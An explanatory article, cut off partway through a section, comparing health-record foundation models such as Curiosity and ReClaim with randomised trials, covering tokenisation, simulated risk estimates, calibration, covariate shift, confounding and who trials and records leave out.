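# Foundation models trained on routine health records and the bias of narrow trial cohorts

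## Trial cohorts, routine records and the models trained on them

A foundation model for health records is a large neural network trained on the records that routine care produces, often for millions of patients. Hospitals and researchers can then use it for tasks that nobody chose in advance, such as estimating the risk of a stroke, the length of a hospital stay or next year's spending. Evidence about treatments has traditionally come from randomised trials, which enrol hundreds or thousands of people who meet strict entry criteria. Researchers disagree about whether models trained on routine records avoid the narrowness of trial populations. The disagreement centres on how each kind of data is produced and how a model uses it.

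### Randomised trials

A randomised trial assigns treatments by chance. Before it starts, the investigators write eligibility criteria, the rules on who may enter. A trial of a new drug to prevent stroke might accept adults aged 50 to 80 with an irregular heartbeat and exclude anyone with kidney failure, a recent bleed or advanced cancer. These patients are excluded because failing kidneys clear many drugs more slowly, a second bleed could be fatal, and a patient who dies of cancer in the third month provides little information about strokes. Staff then look for eligible patients, explain the study and ask for consent. People who live far from a trial hospital may never hear of the study, and some who do hear of it decline. Once participants have consented, a computer randomly assigns each one to the new drug or the comparison.

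Randomisation makes the comparison fair because it cuts the link between a patient's condition and the treatment that patient gets. Sicker people, richer people and people who forget their pills end up in both groups in about equal proportions, and so do people with traits that nobody measured. Chance can still put a few more smokers in one group, but its influence shrinks as enrolment grows. Statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance could plausibly produce, and they can attribute a difference well beyond that range to the treatment. The US Food and Drug Administration also classifies clinical studies by how treatment is assigned. Under *Real-World Data* (2024), its guidance on health records and insurance claims, a study is interventional if a protocol assigns the treatment and observational if the treatment follows from routine care.

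None of this determines who takes part in a trial. A trial that excludes people over 80 gives a sound comparison among younger people, but it doesn't show whether the drug works as well for an 86-year-old woman with failing kidneys. A prediction model trained on data from that trial has no examples of patients like her.

### Health records, claims and registries

Regulators call information from ordinary care and its administration "real-world data". "Routine health records" is a plainer name for the same information, which comes from three sources with rather different gaps.

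As clinicians work, they add diagnoses, blood pressures and laboratory results to a patient's electronic health record, which stores each with a date or time. The record is rich in clinical detail, including test values, scans and free-text notes, but it largely covers only care given at the institution that keeps it. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models to Unlock Real-World Evidence from Nationwide Medical Claims*, point out that such records also lack a defined period of observation. A year without entries may mean that the patient was healthy or went to a different hospital. The contents also vary with local habits, software and billing, since the same entries are often used to bill for care, as the FDA notes.

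An insurance claim is a request for payment that lists codes for diagnoses, procedures and medicines, with their costs. The insurer receives it from whichever doctor or pharmacy provided the care. Insurers also record when each person's cover began and ended, which helps researchers tell whether someone with no claims in a given year was still insured. Ma and colleagues used claims from more than 200 million Americans to build a model called ReClaim. Claims lack clinical detail, such as how high a patient's blood sugar was or how severe their heart failure was. Coders may also classify the same illness differently, and insurers correct claims after the first submission. Each file covers only the people in its own scheme. According to Rethinking Clinical Trials, an online textbook for trial researchers, the claims files of traditional Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for people aged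 65 and over, omit patients who enrol in the privately run Medicare Advantage plans.

The FDA's *Real-World Data* (2023), a companion guidance, defines a registry as an organised system that collects standardised data on a population with a given disease, condition or drug exposure. Because its founders choose in advance what to record, a registry can include details that claims and health records often miss, such as disease severity, whether patients took their medicine and how they say they feel. It may hold little about their other illnesses. Patients also have to enrol, and depending on the entry rules, the severely ill may be more or less likely to join than the mildly ill. In that respect a disease registry is much like a trial. Population registries, such as the Nordic registers of hospital contacts and deaths, cover nearly every resident but hold less detail on each.

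### From a patient's chart to a sequence of events

Epic Systems, an American company that sells record-keeping software to hospitals, trains a family of models named Curiosity on Cosmos, a pool of de-identified records from more than 300 million patients. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) described the first version, then called Comet. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) described its successor, which has about 4.3 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Both versions convert a patient's chart into a sequence of tokens, discrete units that serve the same role as words in a language model.

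The table shows the conversion for an invented patient who is 68 when her record begins and sees a doctor three times. It omits the department and complaint codes that open each visit, the extra tokens for medication details and the short gaps between events on the same day.

| Date | What happened | Tokens, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Start of record | Woman aged 68 | sex; race; age 68; start year 2020–2024 |
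| March 2022 | High blood pressure, upper reading 152 | office visit starts; I10; upper pressure 140–160; office visit ends |
| Four months pass | | 3–6 months |
| July 2022 | A transient ischaemic attack (a brief blockage of blood to the brain); low-dose aspirin | emergency visit starts; G45; 9; B01; AC; 06; emergency visit ends |
| Thirteen months pass | | 6 months; 6 months |
| August 2023 | Cholesterol test | office visit starts; sample taken; office visit ends; cholesterol test; value range 21 of 30 |

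I10 and G45.9 are codes from the international classification of diseases. Curiosity splits a long code into as many as three tokens, so that related diagnoses share their first token. It also splits aspirin's code in the standard drug classification, B01AC06, into three tokens, and adds further tokens for the route, dose and frequency. Numbers become ranges. The first version sorted laboratory results into ten ranges of equal frequency, which could give a mildly raised value and a dangerous one the same token. The newer version has 30 ranges, with finer steps at the extremes. Long gaps also lose precision, so that thirteen months become two six-month tokens and the extra month is dropped. A recorded death has its own token. If no death is recorded, six-month tokens fill the sequence to the end of observation. These tokens show only that no events were recorded, since the patient may have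 died at home without anyone informing the hospital.

These coding choices can affect how well a model predicts. In *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models on the records of a children's hospital in Toronto, varying only the coding. A single token for a test together with its value ("glucose, third range") beat separate tokens for test and value on 73 of 74 prediction tasks. Marking time by the patient's age in days beat inserting time-gap tokens on 71 of 74. Curiosity uses separate tokens for laboratory values and inserts time gaps, the options that did worse in these comparisons. Guo and colleagues attribute the advantage of combined tokens to the difficulty of learning, from limited data, which value belongs to which test. Curiosity's choices may therefore matter less, because Epic has far more data than one hospital.

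### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the masked alternative

In pretraining, the general training that comes before any particular use, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a record. It receives the sequence up to some point and computes a probability for each of the 14,704 tokens in Curiosity's vocabulary. Suppose it has received the invented record up to the start of the emergency visit and gives G45 a probability of 2%. The real next token is G45, so the penalty is −ln(0.02), or about 3.9, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make G45 more likely after similar histories. If the probability had been 20%, the penalty would have been 1.6. Nobody has to label the data, because the record already contains the correct next token. Curiosity's training set covers 172 million patients and 289 billion tokens, and training went through it about two and a half times.

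The model learns to predict the next entry in a record. Some patterns in those entries are medical, such as strokes following transient ischemic attacks, and others reflect the habits of clinics and billing offices. When developers join all the histories end to end and cut training passages from the result, each patient contributes in proportion to the length of their history. Most of the training data therefore comes from people who are often ill. In the data behind *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026), the distribution of patients by record length peaks near 100 tokens, while the distribution of tokens seen in training peaks among patients with about 10,000.

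The main alternative to next-event training is to hide some events and train the model to fill them in from the events before and after. If G45.9 were hidden in the invented record, such a model could use the high blood pressure before it and the aspirin after it. BEHRT and Med-BERT, two early models of this type, learned from 1.6 million and 28 million patients respectively, according to Waxler and colleagues. TransformEHR, a variant, hides all the codes of a later visit and reconstructs them from the preceding history. This masked training produces a compact numerical summary of a patient rather than a model that generates future events, so developers usually add a second stage of training before using it for prediction.

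That later stage, fine-tuning, adapts a pretrained model to one task or site using examples with known outcomes. Ma and colleagues report that training ReClaim on disease prediction after the general stage raised its average score by 13.8 points, on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect prediction scores 100. Zero-shot prediction skips this stage, so the model answers a question it was not specifically trained on. Curiosity does this by simulation.

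### How simulated futures become a risk

The simulation starts at the end of the invented patient's visit in August 2023. The model computes probabilities for the next token and randomly draws one according to them, such as a gap of three to six months. It adds that token to her history and repeats the process until the simulated history covers, say, two years. Running the simulation 100 times from the same starting point produces 100 possible futures. If 12 of them contain a stroke, her predicted two-year risk of stroke is 12%. The same futures also give her risk of kidney disease or hospital admission without further simulation, which explains much of the method's appeal.

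Some futures run out of their allotted tokens before two years have passed. Waxler and colleagues leave these out unless the event has already occurred:

risk = futures with a stroke ÷ (futures with a stroke + stroke-free futures that reach two years)

If 8 of the 88 stroke-free simulations end early and are discarded, the patient's estimated risk rises from 12/100 to 12/92, or 13%. The change is small here, but Nagarathnam and colleagues acknowledge that discarding unfinished simulations disproportionately affects long periods and histories with many events, so the remaining simulations are not fully representative.

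Simulating a limited number of futures also adds random error. With 100 futures and a true model risk of 12%, repeated runs would mostly give estimates between about 6% and 18%. The problem is worse for rare outcomes. Solo, McDermott and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models*, consider an event that affects one patient in 10,000. A patient at ten times that risk has a 1 in 1,000 chance of the event in each simulated future, so 100 futures will contain no event about 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905). She then gets a score of zero, the same as almost everybody else. Their method prevents the event from occurring during the simulation and uses the probability *p*, which the model already computes, that it would have occurred at each step. The risk is then 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃) and so on. A simulated future without a stroke, but with stroke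 probabilities of 1%, 2% and 1% at three steps, contributes 3.95% instead of zero. Chandak, Kondas and colleagues, in *EveryQuery*, drop simulation and pretrain a model to answer direct questions about a given code within a given time.

Better arithmetic gives a more precise estimate of the probabilities a model assigns, but it cannot make those probabilities correct. In Stanford HAI's *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (2026), Suhana Bedi, Jason Fries and Nigam Shah argue that the frequencies come from simulated patterns and need not match the rate at which real patients fall ill. Checking the frequencies against outcomes would show whether they do.

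### Two ways to score a prediction

The usual score is the AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not. Suppose a model predicts stroke risks of 30%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 2% for five patients, and the patients at 30% and 10% go on to have strokes. Of the six possible pairs of one patient who had a stroke and one who did not, the model orders five correctly. Its only mistake is ranking the patient at 20% above the one at 10%. The AUROC is therefore five out of six, or 0.83, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. Curiosity scores 0.80 for predicting readmission within 30 days of an adult's discharge from hospital. A related measure, the C-index, applies the same idea to the time until an event.

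Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the rates that actually occur. If a model assigns a stroke risk of 12% to each of 200 patients, about 24 of them should have a stroke. If only 12 do, the model overstates the risk twofold for such patients. The AUROC does not detect this error because it depends only on the order of the predictions. In the example of five patients, doubling every prediction, to 60%, 40%, 20%, 10% and 4%, leaves the order unchanged and the AUROC at 0.83. But a doctor who offers treatment to everyone above 15% would now treat three of the five instead of two. A model used in a clinic with healthier patients can therefore have a good AUROC there and still lead to too many people being treated.

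### Three meanings of bias, and two questions

People in this debate use the word "bias" for at least three different faults, and more data of the same kind does not necessarily fix any of them.

Selection bias arises when the people in the data differ from the people of interest. A trial that excludes anyone over 80 has this bias when its results are applied to a geriatric ward, and insurance claims data have it when they are used to study people without insurance.

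Measurement bias arises when the record differs from the truth. In TRANSLATE-ACS, a study of patients after a heart attack, investigators compared events in claims with physicians' reviews of the cases. According to Rethinking Clinical Trials, agreement was modest for heart attacks and strokes and poor for bleeding. These errors do the most harm when they affect some groups more than others. If one group of patients sees doctors less often, more of its illnesses go unrecorded, and a model will learn that the group is healthy.

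Confounding by indication is a false treatment effect that appears because doctors choose treatments according to how ill patients are. For example, doctors might prescribe a drug that has no effect mostly to patients at high risk of stroke. Of 1,000 patients who take it, 800 have a 20% risk of stroke and 200 have a 5% risk, so 170 strokes are expected. Of 1,000 who do not take it, 200 have the higher risk and 800 the lower, so 80 are expected. The drug appears to raise the risk of stroke from 8% to 17%. If the data include each patient's level of risk, an analyst can compare patients at the same risk and see the effect disappear. If the doctors judged the risk from something they did not record, the analyst cannot do this, and having ten million records instead of 2,000 would only make the wrong answer more precise. Random assignment would have given both groups about the same mix of patients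 and about the same number of strokes.

Predicting what will happen to a patient is different from estimating what a treatment does. The association between the useless drug and risk is valid for prediction: a patient who takes the drug really does have a risk of 17%, because the prescription reflects her doctor's assessment of her. Estimating the drug's effect requires comparing her risk with and without it, which the association doesn't measure. Suppose a researcher added the drug to a patient's history, simulated 100 futures with it and 100 without, and subtracted one risk from the other. With a model that had learned these records faithfully, the drug would appear to increase risk by nine percentage points, even though it has no effect.

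Among the developers, Nagarathnam and colleagues write that predicting events after a recorded change of treatment is not the same as estimating the causal effect of changing care, and Waxler and colleagues leave what-if questions to future work. *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026), a review, likewise states that medical foundation models can forecast outcomes but generally do not explicitly represent how an intervention changes the course of a disease. Estimating causal effects from records requires a further method, such as target trial emulation, in which researchers analyse the records according to the protocol of a trial they would have liked to run.

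The disputed claim therefore has two parts, one for each question. The first is that a foundation model pretrained on broad routine health records predicts outcomes for ordinary clinic patients more accurately than a model built on the participants of randomised trials. The second is that it also supports less biased estimates of treatment effects for those patients than the trial-based model does. The reason given for both is that routine records cover more kinds of patients and care.

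## Three positions on whether broader data reduce bias

Developers of large record-based models tend to argue that broader data reduce bias. Some epidemiologists reply that routine records replace the biases of trials with different ones, and that the size of the datasets makes the resulting errors look trustworthy. Bodies that set standards for medical evidence usually prefer trials for measuring what a treatment does, and records for describing who the patients are and how often they fall ill. Hardly anyone holds one of these views without qualification. The developers concede a good deal to their critics, many of whom work with routine records themselves.

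### The case for breadth

If a model's training data include no one like an 86-year-old woman with failing kidneys, its prediction for her rests on patients unlike her, and the data can't show how wrong it is. Chris Tomlinson of University College London, who leads work on Foresight, a model trained on health service records from across England, has made this argument. NIHR Maudsley BRC (2025), a London research centre, quoted him as saying that if a model is to benefit all patients with all conditions, "the AI needs to have seen that during training". He added that research often excludes minority groups and people with rare diseases. According to NIHR UCLH BRC's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*, covering the entire population lets the model make predictions across all demographics. Since any model can produce a prediction for anyone,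 the claim that needs testing is that broader data will make predictions better for the groups that research often excludes.

Variety also needs numbers behind it. Ten yes-or-no traits, such as diabetes, kidney disease or a previous stroke, combine in 1,024 ways, so a trial with 1,000 participants cannot include even one patient of every kind. Twenty traits combine in about a million ways, which is beyond almost any trial but within reach of a national claims file. (Thirty traits give about a billion combinations, and there the largest record collections run short too.)

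Waxler and colleagues write that Comet was trained on data that are "broad, rich, representative, and real". In August 2025 Cosmos pooled records from 310 health systems in the United States, Canada, Lebanon and Saudi Arabia, and it merges the records of patients who have used more than one system. Its developers describe the American part as largely representative of the census. They also found that, for a given amount of computing, training worked best with about 1,000 tokens per parameter, far more than for ordinary text. A large model therefore needs more patient histories than one hospital is likely to hold.

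Ma and colleagues, who built ReClaim, object that "most models are trained on single health systems or modest-sized cohorts", and they expect further gains from "more diverse populations". Both groups compare their data with smaller collections of records, not with trials, and Ma and colleagues describe routine data as a complement to trials. Still, the argument extends fairly easily to trials, since a trial is a modest-sized cohort with unusually strict entry rules.

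Broader data might also help with estimating treatment effects. To compare treated and untreated patients fairly, analysts usually adjust for hand-picked characteristics such as age, diagnoses and other medicines. Ma and colleagues also adjust for a foundation model's numerical summary of each patient's whole history. A doctor's judgement that someone is frail may not appear in any single code, but it may show up indirectly in a run of falls, home visits and abandoned prescriptions. A model pretrained on millions of histories could learn that pattern, which would let the analyst adjust for part of what the doctor didn't record.

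### When a narrow sample does harm

A model can sometimes predict risk accurately for a group missing from its data. Suppose the yearly risk of an illness doubles with each decade of age, from 5% at 60 to 10% at 70, 20% at 80 and 40% at 90, and a trial enrols only people aged 60 to 70. A straight line fitted to the trial's data rises by half a percentage point a year, so it predicts 15% at 80 and 20% at 90, both too low. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of the risk predicts the risk correctly at both ages, because each doubling adds the same amount (ln 2, or about 0.69) to the logarithm.

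| Age | True yearly risk | Straight line, trial aged 60–70 | Line on the logarithm, same trial | Straight line, equal numbers at all four ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 1.5% |
| 70 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 13% |
| 80 | 20% | 15% | 20% | 24.5% |
| 90 | 40% | 20% | 40% | 36% |

Inside the trial, the two models give nearly the same results. At 65 the straight line gives 7.5% and the true risk is 7.1%, a difference of about four cases in 1,000 people, which chance would easily hide. The analysts would need some other reason to choose the logarithm, perhaps from biology or earlier studies.

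The harm therefore comes from a narrow sample combined with a wrong model form. Broader data help when the form is wrong, but not for everybody. The last column shows a straight line fitted to equal numbers of people at all four ages. At 90, this line is much closer to the true risk than the line from the narrow trial. At 60, however, it predicts a risk of 1.5%, less than a third of the true risk, which the narrow trial's line got right. A straight line cannot follow the curve, so adding older patients moves some of its error to younger ones. The logarithmic model also has limits, since its predicted risk exceeds 100% soon after age 103.

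Statisticians call this kind of mismatch covariate shift, a covariate being any characteristic used for prediction. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, define it by two conditions. The characteristics *x* have a different distribution in the training data and in the population where the model will be used, while the probability of the outcome *y* for given characteristics is the same in both:

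trial: p(x, y) = p(y | x) × p_trial(x)

clinic: p(x, y) = p(y | x) × p_clinic(x)

In the example, *x* is age. The trial and the clinic differ in how many 80-year-olds they have, but an 80-year-old's risk is 20% in both.

Hidetoshi Shimodaira's 2000 paper, *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, set out the classic correction. It weights each patient in the training data by p_clinic(x) ÷ p_trial(x), where x is the patient's characteristics. If 80-year-olds make up 30% of the clinic and 10% of the trial data, each of them counts three times. When a straight line is fitted to a curved relationship, the weighted fit approaches the best straight line for that clinic, given enough data. If the model can represent the true curve, the weights become unnecessary, because the same curve fits best whatever the mix of patients.

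Gogolashvili and colleagues extended the result to a broad family of flexible models. When such a model cannot match the true relationship exactly, its fit still depends on the mix of patients in its training data, however large the dataset. This can happen if, for example, the model assumes smooth curves but recorded diagnoses jump at the age when people gain insurance. A model with very many parameters can come close to almost any curve, so the problem shrinks. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) makes a similar argument, that modern large-scale models are flexible enough to count as approximately right in form. The best theoretical case for scale is therefore that a sufficiently flexible model trained on patients of every age can learn the curve without anyone guessing its form in advance, even if the patient mix differs from the clinic's.

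Reweighting does need trial patients of every age. If 90-year-olds make up 10% of the clinic and none of the trial, their weight is 10 divided by zero. Statisticians call this a lack of overlap, or a violation of positivity. A flexible model makes the problem worse, because countless curves fit the data between ages 60 and 70 equally well but diverge beyond that range. A huge model trained on the trial alone would have less to guide its prediction at 90 than the simple logarithmic line, whose rigid form happens to be correct. The arguments for large models and for broad data therefore depend on each other.

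*Bayesian Propensity Score Predictive Inference for Extending Trial Findings to Target Populations* (2026) distinguishes groups that a trial could have enrolled but that are rare or absent in its sample from groups that had no chance of entering. If a group could have enrolled, an analyst can extrapolate from similar participants, at the risk of using the wrong model, and a larger trial would help. If a group had no chance of entering, a larger trial under the same rules would still include none of its members, so the analyst must make further assumptions or leave the group out of the target population. *Regularizing Extrapolation in Causal Inference* (2025) gives a real example from research on medication for opioid addiction, in which overlap between the trial and the target population fails for Hispanic women who have used both amphetamines and benzodiazepines. Each of these traits could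 be fairly common in a trial even if no participant had all of them.

Researchers usually handle the gap in one of two ways, and *Transportability without positivity* (2023) criticizes both. They can restrict the target population to people like those in the trial, which here means predicting only for patients aged 60 to 70 and leaving the original question unanswered. Or they can drop the characteristic that causes the gap from the analysis, which is safe only if that characteristic hardly matters. Without age, every patient in the example, including the 90-year-olds, would get the trial's average risk of about 7%.

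### One set of biases for another

Covariate shift assumes that the risk for a given kind of patient is the same in the training data as in the clinic. Critics of routine records doubt this assumption most. Suppose a record system covers every age, but half the cases among 90-year-olds go unrecorded because frail people in nursing homes are seldom sent for tests. The records then show a risk of 20% at age 90 instead of the true 40%. A perfectly flexible model trained on them predicts 20%, the same wrong answer that the straight line gave from a trial without any 90-year-olds.

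More records would make the recorded rate of 20% more precise without bringing it closer to the true 40%. With 4 recorded cases among 20 patients, a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 6% to 44%, which includes the true rate. With 200,000 recorded cases among a million patients, it runs from 19.9% to 20.1%, which excludes it. Goldstein, Olivieri-Mui and Burstyn (2025), in *Are Aggregated Electronic Health Record Datasets Good for Research?*, warn that without better data quality researchers are "only more precisely measuring a biased effect". Their warning concerns pooled platforms such as Epic's Cosmos, its commercial rival TriNetX and the US government's All of Us programme, though they consider these useful for some purposes, including studying rare diseases and detecting side effects.

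Goldstein and colleagues are not persuaded by the comparison of Cosmos with the census, which covers age, race, Hispanic ethnicity, type of insurance and the social vulnerability of the patient's community. The census contains little about health, so agreement on those five measures cannot show that the patients are as ill as the population. For example, a town might have 1,000 residents aged 70, of whom 100 have heart failure. If all 100 see a doctor but only half of the other 900 do, the records cover 550 people, and 18% of them have heart failure instead of 10%. The records would still match these residents on age, and could match them on the other four measures too.

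Pooling can also obscure the information needed to correct such errors. An analyst who knew how often each hospital missed a diagnosis could correct for it hospital by hospital. But pooled datasets usually omit the source hospital of each record to protect privacy, so the analyst cannot make those corrections or check whether an association holds at every hospital.

*Big data*, a review of statistical issues, warns of "superficially highly precise but potentially biased estimates" and also raises a subtler problem with size. Patients of the same hospital resemble one another, and a calculation that ignores this understates the uncertainty. If a million patients come from 100 hospitals, with 10,000 in each, and the correlation between patients of the same hospital is only 0.01, they carry about as much information for estimating an average as 9,900 unrelated patients (1,000,000 ÷ (1 + 9,999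 × 0.01)).

In research on health inequalities, *Big Data in Context* uses the term "data chauvinism" for overconfidence that more data will by itself remove disparities. Its cautionary example is Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of flu from a large volume of online searches. The searches were not a reliable measure of flu, and the project's estimates were higher than the figures US health authorities compiled from laboratory reports.

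For treatment effects, the objection is that any model gives identical outputs for two patients with identical records, even if they look very different to a doctor. Shishir Rao supervised a heart failure study in which neither standard statistics nor a deep learning model reproduced trial results. In a University of Oxford article, he said that "you cannot compute your way to information that was never recorded". His colleague Kazem Rahimi concluded that "we should still run the trial" where the stakes are high and a trial is feasible. Ma and colleagues could answer that much of what looks unrecorded is recorded indirectly, through falls and abandoned prescriptions. Whether that is true depends on the illness and the record system.

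Critics also complain that developers seldom test the benefits they promise. Of 84 foundation models for clinical text or coded records published before March 2023, most were trained on published biomedical papers or small clinical datasets. One popular dataset, MIMIC-III, covers fewer than 40,000 patients, all from intensive care at one Boston hospital. A foundation model's training population could therefore be about as unrepresentative as any trial's. For the 34 models that used coded records, developers had mostly shown that they predicted better than older methods, and fairly often that they needed fewer labelled examples. They had shown little about cheaper deployment or new clinical uses, which were supposed to justify the expense. The results were also hard to compare because papers defined the same task, such as predicting a long hospital stay, in different ways.

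The usual scores may not suit a hospital's needs. AUROC doesn't reflect how many patients the staff can help. If a nursing team can follow up ten patients a day, the hospital needs to know how many of the ten highest-ranked patients are actually in danger, and two models with the same AUROC can differ widely on that.

Some of this criticism is now out of date. Comet and ReClaim learned from far larger and more varied populations, and their developers tested Comet on 78 tasks and ReClaim on more than 1,000 diseases. But Waxler and colleagues scored Comet on all test patients together and left accuracy and calibration within subgroups to later work, although the benefit of broader data ought to appear there. Both groups acknowledge that their kind of data has gaps in coverage, and Ma and colleagues add that financial incentives affect how claims are coded.

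### Different data for different questions

NICE, which advises the health service in England on which treatments to use, prefers trials for some purposes and real-world data, such as health records, for others. Its *Methods for real-world studies of comparative effects* sets out randomised trials as the preferred design for comparing treatments, but gives other studies a role where trials are absent, poor or not relevant to the question. For most other purposes, including checking whether trial results apply to the health service's patients, NICE prefers real-world data that represent the population of interest.

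Random assignment keeps the comparison fair but does not make the participants' overall level of risk typical. *Assessing and presenting summaries of evidence in Cochrane Reviews* explains that investigators may deliberately enrol people at high risk, because more events allow a smaller trial. GRADE, a widely used system for rating medical evidence, therefore recommends taking baseline risk (the risk without the treatment) from well-designed observational studies. If there are none, it uses the median risk in the trials' control groups.

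Suppose a trial in people aged 60 to 70 finds that a drug cuts the yearly risk in the earlier example by a quarter. At 60 the risk falls from 5% to 3.75%, so doctors must treat 80 people for a year to prevent one case. If good records show a risk of 20% at 80 and the drug works equally well there, the risk falls to 15% and treating 20 people for a year prevents one case. The total benefit also depends on the mix of patients. A clinic with 100 patients at each of the four ages would expect 75 cases a year, of which the drug would prevent about 19. Applying the trial's average risk of 7% to all 400 patients would give an estimate of only 7 cases prevented.

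Medical researchers already make such calculations. *Predictive approaches to heterogeneous treatment effects* describes how Dorresteijn and colleagues took patients' cardiovascular risks from existing prediction models and multiplied them by the average risk reduction in a trial of rosuvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug. *The real-world impact of National Institute for Health and Care Excellence's real-world evidence framework* reports that NICE committees have also applied relative effects from trials to event rates from routine data.

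Combining the two sources this way assumes that the relative effect is the same in patients the trial never enrolled, which is again an extrapolation. If the drug cut the risk of 80-year-olds by only a tenth, doctors would have to treat 50 of them to prevent one case, and side effects might outweigh the benefit. More elaborate methods of combining the sources try to relax this assumption.

The other weak point is that describing the records is not enough to establish baseline risk, because many of the patients already take the drug. If half of the 80-year-olds take it, regardless of how ill they are, the records show an average risk of 17.5%, not the 20% that they would face untreated. In practice, doctors consider how ill patients are when prescribing, so estimates of the untreated risk are subject to confounding by indication.

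### Where they part

Much of the dispute is about facts that researchers can check. Broader data can reduce bias only if routine records include the people whom trials leave out. Some of those people, such as the very old, use a lot of care and should be well represented in the records. Others may avoid both doctors and trials, or lack insurance and so be missing from claims data. Researchers can check who is included by comparing the records with an outside measure of the population, if they have one that covers health as well as age and race.

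Including patients in the records is of limited use if their entries are wrong. The pattern of errors matters more than their number. If a record system misses half of all cases at every age, a model trained on it will estimate everyone's risk at half its true value but still rank patients correctly, and a hospital could rescale the estimates. If the system misses cases mainly among the poor or the very old, the ranking will be wrong, and testing the model on the same records will not reveal the error.

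Testing whether record-based models predict better than trial-based ones requires a direct comparison on the same clinic patients. But a model trained on 100 million records might beat one trained on 1,000 trial participants because it had more data, regardless of who the patients were. To isolate the effect of broader data, researchers would have to include a model trained on only 1,000 patients drawn from the records, use the same method for each model, and confirm the outcomes independently of the records.

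Supporters of broader data also expect a model trained on hundreds of hospitals to lose little accuracy at a new one. Critics expect its accuracy to fall because coding habits and patients differ between hospitals and care changes from year to year. External validation can test these predictions, though the test is weak if the new hospital uses the same software and belongs to the same data pool as the training hospitals.

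The positions disagree about which patients would gain most from broader data. If models work poorly for some groups mainly because those groups are missing from the data, adding them should help them most and narrow the gap between groups. If the main reason is that their illnesses go unrecorded, a larger model may improve mainly for patients with full records, and the gap could widen even as average accuracy rises.

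The camps disagree most sharply about treatment effects. Ma and colleagues hope that learned summaries of a patient's history will remove much of the confounding, while Rao and Rahimi expect them to fail wherever doctors act on things they do not write down. Unusually, analysts can test this by trying to reproduce from records an effect that a trial has already measured, but only for patients like those in the trial. Trials provide no benchmark for an 86-year-old woman whom all of them excluded, and an estimate from records that agrees with the trials for 65-year-olds could still be wrong for her.

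## Who is missing from trials and who is missing from records

Trials miss people who don't meet the entry rules, live too far away or refuse to take part. Routine records miss people who lack insurance, rarely see a doctor, refuse to share their data or live in a country that has not pooled its records. These are often different people. An 86-year-old with failing kidneys, whom many trials would turn away, may have hundreds of entries in a hospital's records. A healthy 30-year-old who changes jobs every year could join a trial, but any one insurer would have few records of them.

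### Who enrols in trials

The FDA publishes the make-up of the main trials behind each new drug it approves. Its *Drug Trials Snapshots Summary Report 2025*, the newest edition, covers 46 drugs and about 26,000 participants. The table's figures are sums of the report's figures for individual drugs.

| Area of medicine | Drugs | Participants | Aged 65 or over | Black | In the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
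| Heart, blood, kidney, hormones | 11 | 4,131 | 31% | 10% | 20% |
| Autoimmune, inflammatory, lung | 9 | 6,877 | 36% | 2% | 24% |
| Infections | 3 | 6,455 | 5% | 17% | 20% |
| Nerves and mind | 2 | 2,600 | 6% | 23% | 95% |
| Cancers | 16 | 3,884 | 26% | 3% | 20% |
| Reproductive, urinary, rare metabolic | 3 | 972 | 0% | 14% | 48% |
| Eyes and imaging | 2 | 1,629 | 29% | 10% | 100% |
| All | 46 | 26,548 | 22% | 10% | 34% |

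Black participants make up 10% of the total, not far below their share of the American population, which is about 14%. But roughly 60% of them took part in the trials of just three products: an antibody for infants, a painkiller and a gonorrhoea drug. In the cancer trials they were 3% of participants, and in the autoimmune and lung trials 2%. Women made up 45% of participants in the heart, blood, kidney and hormone trials, leaving out diseases that affect one sex, and 55% in the autoimmune and lung trials. (A chart in the FDA's report puts women at 36% in the cancer trials, but its figures for single drugs add up to 56%, or 45% without a breast cancer drug.)

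Whether older people's share of trial participants is too low depends on who has the disease. Half of the 2025 approvals were for rare diseases, some of which mainly affect children or young adults, while 79% of participants in the trials of a drug for pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that mostly affects older people, were at least 65. The share also varies with the mix of drugs approved each year. People aged 65 or over made up 36% of cancer participants in the FDA's *Drug Trials Snapshots Summary Report 2024* and 26% a year later, a drop that reflects which cancer drugs won approval more than how trials recruit. The FDA also puts everyone aged 65 or over in one group, so its figures don't show how many participants were 86.

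Demographic figures on trial participants leave out their other illnesses, which matter at least as much for a model of ordinary patients. For example, the US National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American medical research, announced figures on participants' sex, race, ethnicity and age (NIH, 2026). In *Representation of people with comorbidity and multimorbidity in clinical trials of novel drug therapies*, Hanlon, Hannigan and colleagues (2019) took individual data on 122,969 participants in 116 industry trials and inferred from their medicines which of 21 other illnesses they had. They did the same for patients with the same main conditions in a sample of 2.3 million people in Wales. On average, trial participants had about half as many other illnesses as these patients. Still, 40–60% of participants in the trials for osteoporosis and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease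 had at least three conditions.

Even within one disease, the share of ordinary patients who would qualify for a trial varies widely between trials. In *External validity of randomised controlled trials in asthma*, Travers, Marsh and colleagues (2007) surveyed randomly chosen adults in New Zealand, found 179 with current asthma and checked them against the entry rules of 17 major trials cited in international guidelines. The typical trial would have accepted 4% of them, with a range of 0% to 36%. The study is old and small, and asthma trials are probably an extreme case because they often require a particular response to lung tests.

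### What entry rules change in cancer trials

A low share of eligible patients is a problem only if the excluded patients would have fared differently from those included. Two studies of cancer patients examined this using records from Flatiron Health, a company that pools data from American cancer clinics, and their findings seem at first to conflict.

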